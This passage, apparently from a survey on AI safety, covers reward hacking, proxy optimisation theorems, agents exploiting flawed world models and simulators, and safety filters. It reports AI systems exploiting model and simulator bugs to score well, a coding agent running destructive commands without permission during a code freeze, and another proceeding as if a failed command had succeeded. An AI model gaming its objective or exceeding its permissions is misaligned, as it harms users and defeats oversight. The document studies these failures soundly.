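The proof uses *visit counts*, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Suppose π has a higher value than π′ under the true model but a lower value under the learned model. In the true environment, let the proxy reward for each action in each state be the visit count of π′ minus that of π. Under this proxy, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between their visit counts, which is always positive. π still has the higher value under the true reward, so the true reward and the proxy are hackable.

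In the three-door example from the previous section, this rewriting preserves little beyond the reversed ranking. The robot's model rates the lift, the ramp and the stairwell 10, 0 and 0, so it wrongly ranks a coin toss between the lift and the stairwell above the ramp. The coin toss uses the lift and the stairwell half the time each, so the invented proxy rates the lift ½, the ramp −1 and the stairwell ½. Under this proxy, the coin toss scores ½ and the ramp −1, which reproduces the reversal. But the proxy also rates the stairwell as highly as the lift, so a robot that maximised it might walk into the stairwell, whereas the robot with the faulty model would take the lift every time.

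A better proxy exists in this case, because rewards of 10, 0 and 0 would reproduce all of the model's ratings. In general, the theorem guarantees only a proxy that reverses the same pair of policies, so the two agents may otherwise behave differently.

A machine with two buttons shows why the reverse fails. The true reward is one point for each press of the left button, and the proxy reward is one point for each press of the right. The only policies are to press left for ever and to press right for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, their true values are 10 and 0 and their proxy values are 0 and 10, so the rewards are hackable. However, the true reward depends only on which button the machine presses, so every possible transition model predicts true values of 10 and 0, and no error about what the buttons do can reverse that ranking.

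The example is deliberately extreme. If a policy could press different buttons in different states, its value would depend on how often each state came up, so the model would matter again. Still, the example shows that some faults in an objective have no equivalent in a model, so an engineer can't expect to remove every harmful reversal by improving predictions.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

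A proxy that ranks a single pair of outcomes in the wrong order may do little harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) ask when optimising a proxy must end badly. They describe the world as a list of attributes people care about, such as safety, comfort and speed. Other things being equal, people always prefer more of each attribute, but increasing any attribute uses up limited resources. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. A robot is given a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

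Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. The proxy doesn't penalise these attributes, but the resources that sustain them can be used elsewhere. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly without lowering its score and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the score, so the process could not have settled there.

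Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, a total of 20. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy score rises from 6 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 18 to 14.1.

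Under the second theorem, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, whichever method the robot uses to optimise. The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction is either infeasible or bad, and that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

The condition about how low an attribute can fall matters a lot, as a two-attribute example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. True utility is happiness x plus beauty y, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to the following outcomes.

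| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The loss is moderate if beauty can't fall below zero. Without that limit, the robot gives up ten units of beauty for an extra 0.07 of happiness, and would give up another ninety for almost no further gain in happiness.

Neth therefore argues that the theorem's assumption is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee any harm. With a floor of zero, a world that starts at 2 of each improves from 4 to 4.25. He argues that the assumption is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail under those functions too. He proposes a simpler condition: some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible world in which that attribute is at its minimum is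 worse than today's. In a world that starts at 3 of each, for example, no amount of happiness makes up for losing all the beauty. Under this condition, the first theorem implies that optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

This version is more convincing because it requires only the judgement that losing one neglected attribute would outweigh any gain elsewhere. But like the original, it describes where optimisation ends, not how soon things get worse. An agent that makes a few small improvements may never get near the harmful outcome.

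Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the robot can keep every attribute missing from its objective constant. With beauty fixed at 3, maximising happiness raises the total from 6 to about 6.58. But to keep the missing attributes constant, the robot has to predict how its actions will affect them, so this repair for a wrong objective depends on the accuracy of its world model.

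Their other remedy is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough. Otherwise, it could destroy a large amount of an attribute missing from the proxy, for a tiny gain, before anyone intervened. Neth objects that people would also have to measure how much every attribute currently matters, and that they used a proxy because such things are hard to measure.

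### Proxies that leave nothing out

More broadly, Neth criticises the resource model for covering only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy can also include every attribute but weight them wrongly, or measure something that only correlates with what people want.

Wrong weights can be much less harmful than omissions. In the example with happiness and beauty, optimising a proxy that weights beauty twice as heavily as happiness gives a total of 6.47, barely below the best possible 6.64. Even a weight nine times too large gives 5.17, and that total stays the same if the floor falls to −100. When happiness is scarce, adding a little more takes few resources, so with a floor of zero, optimising the proxy eliminates happiness only if beauty's weight is at least 19 times that of happiness.

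In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in general, including ones that are not weighted sums. Optimising any proxy that increases with every attribute leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They prove that for every outcome on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads to it, however little people value that outcome. A restaurant's agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely. In the example with a floor of zero, the worst outcome on the frontier has a total of 4.25, the same as when the proxy leaves beauty out.

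The result extends the theory to one of the kinds of proxy that Neth described, but it is weaker than the resource model's theorem, under which *every* proxy that omits an attribute drives that attribute to its minimum if the process settles. In the new result, *some* proxy that includes every attribute leads to the worst outcome on the frontier, but many other such proxies lead to good outcomes.

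Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are right about almost everything. Suppose there are finitely many possible states of the world, people give each a value from 0 to 1, and no state is perfect, meaning none has a value of 1. Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from people's in at most a fraction β of the states. A proxy is *catastrophic* if optimising it ever more strongly always drives the expected human value to its minimum. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can meet the guarantee exactly when β is large enough to permit at least one disagreement. One such proxy copies the human values but gives the worst state a value of 1. If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also be wrong about all of those, so the guarantee can permit as many disagreements as there are perfect states and still rule out catastrophic proxies.

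Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes, but it values the crash most. How often it causes a crash depends on how strongly it optimises. If all outcomes start out equally likely, one optimiser in the paper makes the probability of each outcome proportional to eᵏᵍ, where g is the value the agent gives that outcome and k is the agent's optimising power. The probability of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and the agent needs to be wrong about only one of them to favour a crash.

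The test fails because it limits how often the agent's values are wrong but not how wrong they can be. The 2ε bound from the previous section applies to objectives as well as models. If the agent's values were within 0.1 of people's for every outcome, the outcome it valued most could be at most 0.2 worse, by people's values, than the best one. But establishing this would require checking every outcome, including crashes.

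A similar theorem holds for continuous worlds, where the catastrophic proxy has a narrow spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to agree well with human values. Their theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. To produce one, training would have to err in one place, by the largest possible amount and in the worst direction. A random error seems unlikely to do this, though less unlikely where the worst outcomes are also the ones with the least data.

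Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a more ordinary cause of error, which is that people often reward a step towards a goal as if it were valuable in itself. In their example, an agent moves between three states. It earns nothing in the common state, loses one point per step in an intermediate state, and earns a large reward M at the goal, after which it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε.

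Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 points at the intermediate stage, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Completing the cycle then earns 1.03 proxy points per step, but staying at the intermediate stage earns 5. The best policy by the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. A proxy reward of 1 point at the intermediate stage would have been enough to cause this.

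The agent's model is perfect throughout, and the proxy still gives by far its largest reward for the goal. The policy changes so drastically because the agent can collect the small reward at every step but the large one only about once in a hundred steps. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive in this way when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some easily revisited states are useful steps towards them but have below-average rewards.

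Common methods of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this error. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy, and a method that treats every choice as a sign of immediate enjoyment will make vegetables the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take future rewards into account, a standard method learns how useful each state is for the future instead of how rewarding it is in itself. They also cite an agent, trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, that had to climb a ladder to reach a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Their theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the error to be too restrictive for real settings.

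The remaining proxies merely correlate with what people want, such as a step count used as a measure of health. Neth notes that the first theorem of the resource model covers some of these, because its proof requires only that the proxy increase with the attributes it measures. If health and step count compete for resources, an optimiser that maximises only step count will drive health to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand. This partly answers his objection about the range of proxies. Each kind he lists can fail badly, but for proxies that include every attribute, the theorems show only that some fail, not how likely training is to produce one that does.

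## What has been observed in practice?

The theorems in the earlier sections show that optimising with a wrong model or a wrong objective can lead to bad outcomes, but not how often it does. Most of the practical evidence comes from games and simulators, where failure does no harm and researchers can compare an agent's predictions with what happened. Real accidents are rarer, and they are harder to interpret because outsiders seldom know what the agent predicted before it acted.

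### A video game learned from random play

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which uses a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

Ha and Schmidhuber collected data by having a program play the game 10,000 times with random moves. They then trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together, the two networks could simulate the game. The policy, which they called the controller, was a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable weights. An evolution strategy, which tries random variations and moves towards the ones that score best, set the weights using only simulated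 games. Each round compared 64 controllers over 16 games each, 1,024 in total, so this was a fairly strong optimiser.

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could move so that it disappeared. Neither trick works in the real game. The predictive network's flaws were easier to exploit because the controller's inputs included the network's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

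Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imagined game less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. At a low temperature the network almost always produces the most likely outcome, and at a high temperature the fireballs follow more erratic paths. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in imagined games | Score in the real game |
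|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller survived for almost the full minute in imagined games but for less than six seconds in the real one. Moving at random gave a slightly better real score, 210. The failure came mainly from the model, which left out the hazard altogether, like the robot's map with a missing stairwell. At that temperature the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so almost any controller would have scored near the maximum and evolution had no basis for selecting better ones. The disappearing fireballs are a clearer example of exploitation, because the search had to find the particular movements that made them disappear.

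At 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one and beat the top score of 820 on a public leaderboard. The extra randomness had made the imagined game harder than the real one and its flaws more difficult to exploit. But Ha and Schmidhuber had to compare scores from the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting. Such a comparison is harmless in Doom, but with a car it could involve five sets of test drives, two of them with controllers no better than random. The ± figures show how much scores varied between games, but not how much they would vary between training runs.

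The objective in this experiment was sound, since the aim of the game is to survive. The fault was in the model, and the only harm was to a simulated player. Some of the model's other errors were harmless. For example, it could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room, yet the controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 still did well in the real game.

### Exploits in hand-written simulators

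Bugs in a hand-written simulator can mislead an optimiser in the same way as errors in a learned model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution, which repeatedly copies the best-scoring designs with small random changes. In one group of anecdotes, called "unintended debugging", evolution found and exploited bugs nobody knew about.

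In one case, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable, and the software decides how hard to brake the cable. Large forces can damage the aircraft and injure the pilot, so the score penalised them. Feldt expected a long search, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the recorded value wrapped round to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a perfectly gentle landing, although the same forces would have been disastrous in a real one.

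The objective was reasonable here, but the simulator was wrong, and very little optimisation exposed the error. The case also shows why errors that depend on a plan's true value are so dangerous. The simulator handled moderate forces correctly and failed only for extreme ones, so it gave the worst landings the best scores. No one was harmed, because the system was never built.

Dharna and colleagues describe similar exploits in reinforcement learning. Two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. After long training, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it out through the wall, which left the seekers without a ramp. In an earlier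 version, the playground had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely.

The researchers wanted strategies that people might use, and by that standard the simulator's physics was wrong. But these agents would only act inside the simulator, where surfing on a box works. If they had been trained there to control real robots, the same behaviour would count as model exploitation, because a real robot that climbed onto a box could not travel on it.

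A strange solution does not always mean that the simulator is faulty. Dharna and colleagues also retell a case from the earlier collection in which evolution found that a six-legged robot could move quickly without its feet touching the ground if it flipped onto its back. A real robot might well be able to do the same.

Testing on real equipment avoids a simulator's errors but not faults in the objective. In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, Bird and Layzell evolved an electronic circuit on a physical board, aiming for a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. The score measured how steady the output was over two thousandths of a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but its signal fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers that happened to be stable for long enough to pass the test. The circuit was evaluated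 without a model, and the fault lay in what the score measured.

Such collections show that exploits happen in many kinds of system, but not how common they are. Lehman and colleagues picked a "greatest hits" collection of anecdotes from 90 submissions, and researchers have little reason to submit a story about a simulator that worked as expected.

### Finding and repairing exploitable errors

Developers would prefer to find such errors before an optimiser exploits them. In *RENEW* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, who also co-wrote *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, propose asking people to compare pairs of predictions and say which is more physically realistic. The idea is that most people can recognise an impossible movement even if they could not demonstrate the correct one.

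When people compare a model's predicted routes, the wording of the question matters. Suppose a robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through a wall in a maze. A person asked which of two predicted routes is *better* may well choose the one through the wall because it is shorter, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit. If asked which route is more *realistic*, the person would reject that one. This answer provides information about the model, which contains the error, rather than about the objective.

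The answers then train the model directly. Let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a sequence of events σ. The method assumes that a person will judge σ₀ more realistic than σ₁ with probability

1/(1 + exp[ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)]),

and adjusts the model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Each answer therefore pushes up the probability of the realistic sequence relative to the other. To avoid wasting questions on movements that the model already predicts well, RENEW concentrates on places where three separately trained versions of the model disagree.

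Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the method on simulated mazes. They trained each model on 500 recorded moves and then repaired it with 1,600 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of moves the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze | Before repair | After comparisons from evenly sampled places | After comparisons chosen by RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
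| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

These are large improvements, but a planner needs many correct predictions in a row. If the remaining mistakes in the largest maze were scattered at random, the repaired model would predict every move of a 30-step route correctly 21% of the time, compared with 2% before the repair. The routes a planner chose would probably contain more mistakes than random scattering implies, because a false gap in a wall makes a route look shorter.

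The experiment didn't measure exploitation itself, since no planner used the models before or after the repair. A program that knew the true rules of the maze gave the answers instead of people, so the results don't account for human mistakes. Training a model from scratch also took around a million comparisons to reach an accuracy comparable to that from 1,000 recorded moves.

Repairing a model can also introduce new errors. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, comparisons from evenly sampled places raised the model's average prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043. RENEW, which concentrates on disagreements, reduced it to 0.026. But on two tasks with continuous motion, comparisons from evenly sampled places gave more accurate models than RENEW in one of the two settings tested.

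### A case where predictions and results agreed

Agents that plan with a learned model do not always exploit the model's errors. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for such exploitation in their own planner and found little. The planner takes five candidate plans from a trained policy and adjusts each slightly in the direction that most increases its predicted return. It then executes the first action of the best plan and replans.

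One version of the planner was built on Dreamer, a system that trains its policy on imagined experience, much as Ha and Schmidhuber did. The task was to swing a simulated two-part pendulum upright using a motor at the joint between the parts. The agents' predicted returns stayed close to their actual returns.

Spieler and Behnke suggest two reasons: the planner looked only 15 steps ahead, so prediction errors had little time to build up, and it replanned at every step from a fresh observation. The Doom controller, by contrast, had learned from imagined games that could run for 2,100 steps without correction from the real game.

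Other differences may have helped. The planner was a weak optimiser, using 75 one-step predictions per decision, compared with 120,000 for two of the alternatives in the same tests. It also stayed close to the trained policy, and so probably to situations the model had seen. Dreamer's model keeps learning from the agent's own experience, much as Ross and Bagnell recommend, while the Doom model learned only from random play. The check did not vary these factors one at a time, so it can't show which mattered.

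The result is encouraging but narrow. The detailed check covers one task, with three separately trained agents tested for ten episodes each. Thirty episodes are too few to reveal rare harms. The agents were also far from mastering the task, with an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000, and a more skilful agent might reach states where the model is less accurate.

Results on a harder task were more mixed. Spieler and Behnke studied a different system, TD-MPC2, on a simulated running dog with 38 separate controls. TD-MPC2 relies on a learned estimate of all the reward beyond the next three steps. Early in training, that estimate was too high, as one would expect if the optimiser favoured overrated actions. By the end it was too low, which the same explanation can't account for.

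In a related system, test episodes with larger errors in these estimates tended to have lower returns. This held whether the agent used the trained policy alone or either of two planners, though the relationship was weakest with Spieler and Behnke's own planner. The errors may have caused the low returns, or stumbling may have both lowered the dog's return and made its movement harder to predict.

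### Real damage from a false picture of the situation

Replanning helps only if the agent observes what its model got wrong. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant that can run commands on a user's computer, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the assistant correctly reported that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

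The command to create the folder failed, but the assistant went on as if it had succeeded. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry records that moving the files then reportedly overwrote all but one of them, and that attempts to recover the lost files failed. This probably happened because Windows treats a command to move a file to a nonexistent folder as a command to rename it. Each file would then have taken the missing folder's name and replaced the one before it.

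Gupta described the incident online under the name anuraag2601. In messages quoted in a discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the assistant attributed the loss to a folder command that had probably failed silently and to move commands that it had misread as successful. This explanation fits the sequence of commands that Gupta reported, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is not a reliable record of what caused it, and the evidence comes from a single user.

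The assistant was wrong about the current state of the computer. Its objective was correct, because Gupta wanted the files moved into the new folder. Nothing suggests that it had searched through many plans and settled on one that exploited the error. Each command was a sensible next step if the folder existed, so almost no optimisation was needed to cause real, though limited, damage. Listing the parent folder's contents before moving anything would have revealed the mistake.

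Other accidents with such assistants are less clearly relevant. In an incident that the AI Incident Database describes as similar, a coding agent from Replit reportedly ran destructive commands without permission during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and lost a customer's data. But an agent with an accurate model of the system could also ignore an instruction, so the breach alone is not evidence of a model error.

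A vehicle's inaccurate model of its surroundings has also contributed to serious physical harm. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then drove forward to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite this as a real-world case of model exploitation, because the robotaxi failed to model the pedestrian trapped beneath it.

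The case fits the definition because the error reversed the ranking of two options. Pulling over is usually safer than staying in a lane of traffic, but it is far worse when someone is trapped under the car. However, the car did not need an extensive search to find this plan, because pulling over is a routine response to a collision. In both accidents, the hazard was close to the agent's usual behaviour, so a weak optimiser could easily reach it.

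### Securities designed to suit a rating model

People can also act as optimisers, and a faulty model can then do much more damage. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each pool into layers called tranches. Losses fell on the bottom tranche first and reached the top one only after wiping out the others. Rating agencies used statistical models to rate the risk of each tranche, and many investors relied on the ratings. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) explain how sensitive the ratings were to errors in these models, which understated how likely loans were to default together.

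Suppose a simplified pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money if more than 15 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose instead that every loan has a 3% chance of default in normal times, which have a probability of 90%, and a 23% chance in a slump, which has a probability of 10%. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the top tranche now loses money almost 10% of the time, because a slump makes more than 15 defaults very likely. A model that assumes independence can therefore estimate the risk of each loan correctly and still underestimate the risk to the top tranche by a factor of more than 2,000.

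Issuers could charge more for a security with a higher rating, so they designed pools and tranches to get the best ratings the agencies' models would allow. This also favoured designs whose risk the models underestimated. Coval, Jurek and Stafford report that about 60% of these structured securities had the highest rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Issuers also built new securities out of the lower tranches of existing ones, which magnified any error in the assumed correlation. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in many places defaulted at the same time, and investors lost money on securities that the agencies had rated extremely safe.

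The harm was real, and the optimiser was strong because a whole industry had spent years refining its designs. The model was wrong, but the incentives were also flawed, because issuers earned fees for selling securities and could leave the buyers to bear the losses. The rating agencies also had a conflict of interest, since the issuers paid for the ratings.

The parallel with an AI agent is imperfect because some issuers had reason to doubt the ratings and sold the securities anyway. An agent that plans with a faulty world model has no better prediction to compare it with, so it estimates that the harmful plan is safe. These issuers treated the rating as a target and exploited a model that other people relied on, which is closer to deliberate reward hacking.

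A better match is an investor who trusted the ratings and bought whichever top-rated security paid the most. Securities usually pay more when other buyers consider them riskier, so this investor would have tended to pick the ones with the most misleading ratings, without intending to exploit the error. It is unclear from the history of the crisis how much of the damage came from investors like this and how much came from people who knew the ratings were misleading.

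## Can an agent's own uncertainty keep it away from hazards?

In many of the failures described so far, the agent's model was wrong about situations that were rare or missing in its training data. If the agent could tell where its model was unreliable, it could avoid those situations without knowing what they contained. Researchers call this approach *pessimism*. A pessimistic agent penalises or forbids plans that depend on uncertain predictions.

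A model can be unsure because the outcome is random, as with a coin toss, or because it lacks relevant data, as when it has no record of a car braking while towing a trailer. More data would help only in the second case. Pessimism mainly targets this second kind of uncertainty, called *epistemic uncertainty*.

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, several models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Their predictions have to fit the data where data are plentiful, so they are similar there, but they can differ elsewhere. Suppose four models have learned from a thousand stops by a car without a trailer. They predict decelerations of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 metres per second squared for that car, but might predict 3, 5, 6 and 8 for the same car with a heavy trailer. The largest gap between two predictions rises from 0.2 to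 5, a sign that the planner should not rely on any of the models.

### Penalising or forbidding the unknown

Two methods from 2020 made pessimism a standard part of planning from a fixed set of recorded data. One of them, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), trains four world models and marks an action in a given state as unknown if the largest gap between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. In the version of the world used for planning, every unknown action leads to an artificial halt state where the planner loses points forever, so it learns to avoid those actions.

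Kidambi and colleagues tested the method on simulated running and hopping bodies. Without the prohibition, a policy's real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement inside the model, as would be expected if the optimiser had begun to exploit the model's errors. With the prohibition, performance rose almost steadily, and the predicted score never exceeded the real one by much. However, the data still limit how good the agent can become. A simulated four-legged body scored 3,663 after learning from a partly trained policy's records, but only 1,001 after learning from random movement.

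Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used a penalty instead of a prohibition. The planner maximises

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward, u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Let U(π) be the discounted total of u along the path that the model predicts for policy π. If u never understates the error and λ is large enough, the model's prediction of a policy's value is off by at most λU(π). The penalised value, Ĵ(π) − λU(π), is then never higher than the true value J(π). If a is the policy with the highest penalised value and b is any other policy, it follows that

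J(a) ≥ Ĵ(a) − λU(a) ≥ Ĵ(b) − λU(b) ≥ J(b) − 2λU(b).

This bound improves on the 2ε bound, which required the model to be accurate about every policy. The model can now be badly wrong about some policies, as long as u is large for them. If a hospital robot's total penalty for a familiar corridor is 1 point, the plan it chooses is at most 2 points worse than taking that corridor.

The guarantee holds only if u never understates the error, and no known method ensures this for a large learned model. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any model in their ensemble predicted for the next state, an estimate they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. This estimate also combines randomness in the environment with the model's lack of knowledge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the uncertainty in methods of this type as typically epistemic,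 meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and estimated from disagreement between models. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty to use this kind of estimate to train policies for real robots.

Even with the imperfect estimate, the penalised agent had a higher average score than the same agent without a penalty on 11 of 12 standard combinations of simulated body and dataset. However, these scores measure how well a simulated body runs, and a penalty that improves the average may still allow rare disasters. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. For example, the robot will use an unfamiliar corridor that carries a 15-point penalty if it expects to save 20 points by doing so.

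### How a latent safety filter works

A safety filter replaces any action it predicts to be dangerous with a backup action, however large the reward. Nakamura and colleagues built one that uses camera images to avoid hazards such as spilling an open bag of sweets.

They first train a world model to predict latent states, using recorded images and actions that include some failures. People label the images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on these labels computes the safety margin ℓ(z) of each latent state z.

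The next step is to find the states from which failure is unavoidable. A reinforcement learning program trains inside the world model to approximate the safety value V(z), the smallest margin that would occur under the best policy. The same training produces a backup policy, which picks the action with the highest safety value. In one test, each simulated run began from a real recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, to keep the simulation from drifting too far from the data.

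When the robot is working, its ordinary policy proposes an action and the world model predicts the resulting latent state. If that state's safety value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

The filter uses the same world model for the prediction, the safety value and the backup policy. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous action ends well, the filter approves the action, and the backup policy may even choose it.

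### Treating uncertainty as a failure

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but no training run entered the rectangle. When the model simulated a drive into the rectangle, the imagined car jumped out of it and reappeared somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would wrongly classify driving into the rectangle as safe.

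The predicted image looked perfectly ordinary, so checking whether the predicted state was familiar would not have caught the error. The check has to cover the step itself, meaning the current state together with the proposed action. Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble in which each member predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, and they measure disagreement as

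u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution).

H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals −log Σp². Suppose two models each predict whether an outcome will be left or right. If one model is certain of left and the other is certain of right, each has an entropy of 0, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, so u = 0.69. If both models predict an even split, all the entropies are 0.69 and u = 0. Disagreement between the models therefore raises u, but randomness that they agree on does not.

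The filter also needs a threshold above which uncertainty counts as dangerous. Seo and colleagues set it with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out data. For each held-out run, they compute a level of uncertainty that only a small, fixed share of its steps exceed. They then sort these levels and use one near the top as the threshold. With 99 runs and a 5% tolerance, they would use the 95th smallest. The level for a new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar situations will exceed the threshold.

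Any step whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold counts as a failure, as a visible accident does. The filter then computes safety values as before, so the robot avoids both uncertain steps and states that would make one unavoidable. Seo and colleagues call the method UNISafe. Its performance depends heavily on the threshold. In a simulated car test with no training data from the failure region, the calibrated filter detected 95% of unsafe states, but raising the threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43%.

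In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with MOPO's uncertainty measure | 64% | 25% | 11% |
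| UNISafe with a measure that mixes chance and missing knowledge | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but the arm still failed one time in five. It also replaced 38% of the proposed actions, compared with 7% for the plain filter. The arm had slightly fewer failures in the last row, mainly because it often did nothing useful.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained the world model on 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. They replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter. UNISafe also let a human operator make careful movements freely and stepped in when they became erratic.

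### Models that agree and are wrong

Disagreement reveals an error only if the models make different errors. If four models have learned from a thousand stops on dry roads, they may all predict a deceleration of about 8 on ice, where the true value is 2. The largest gap between them is still 0.2, but each is wrong by about 6. For any ensemble,

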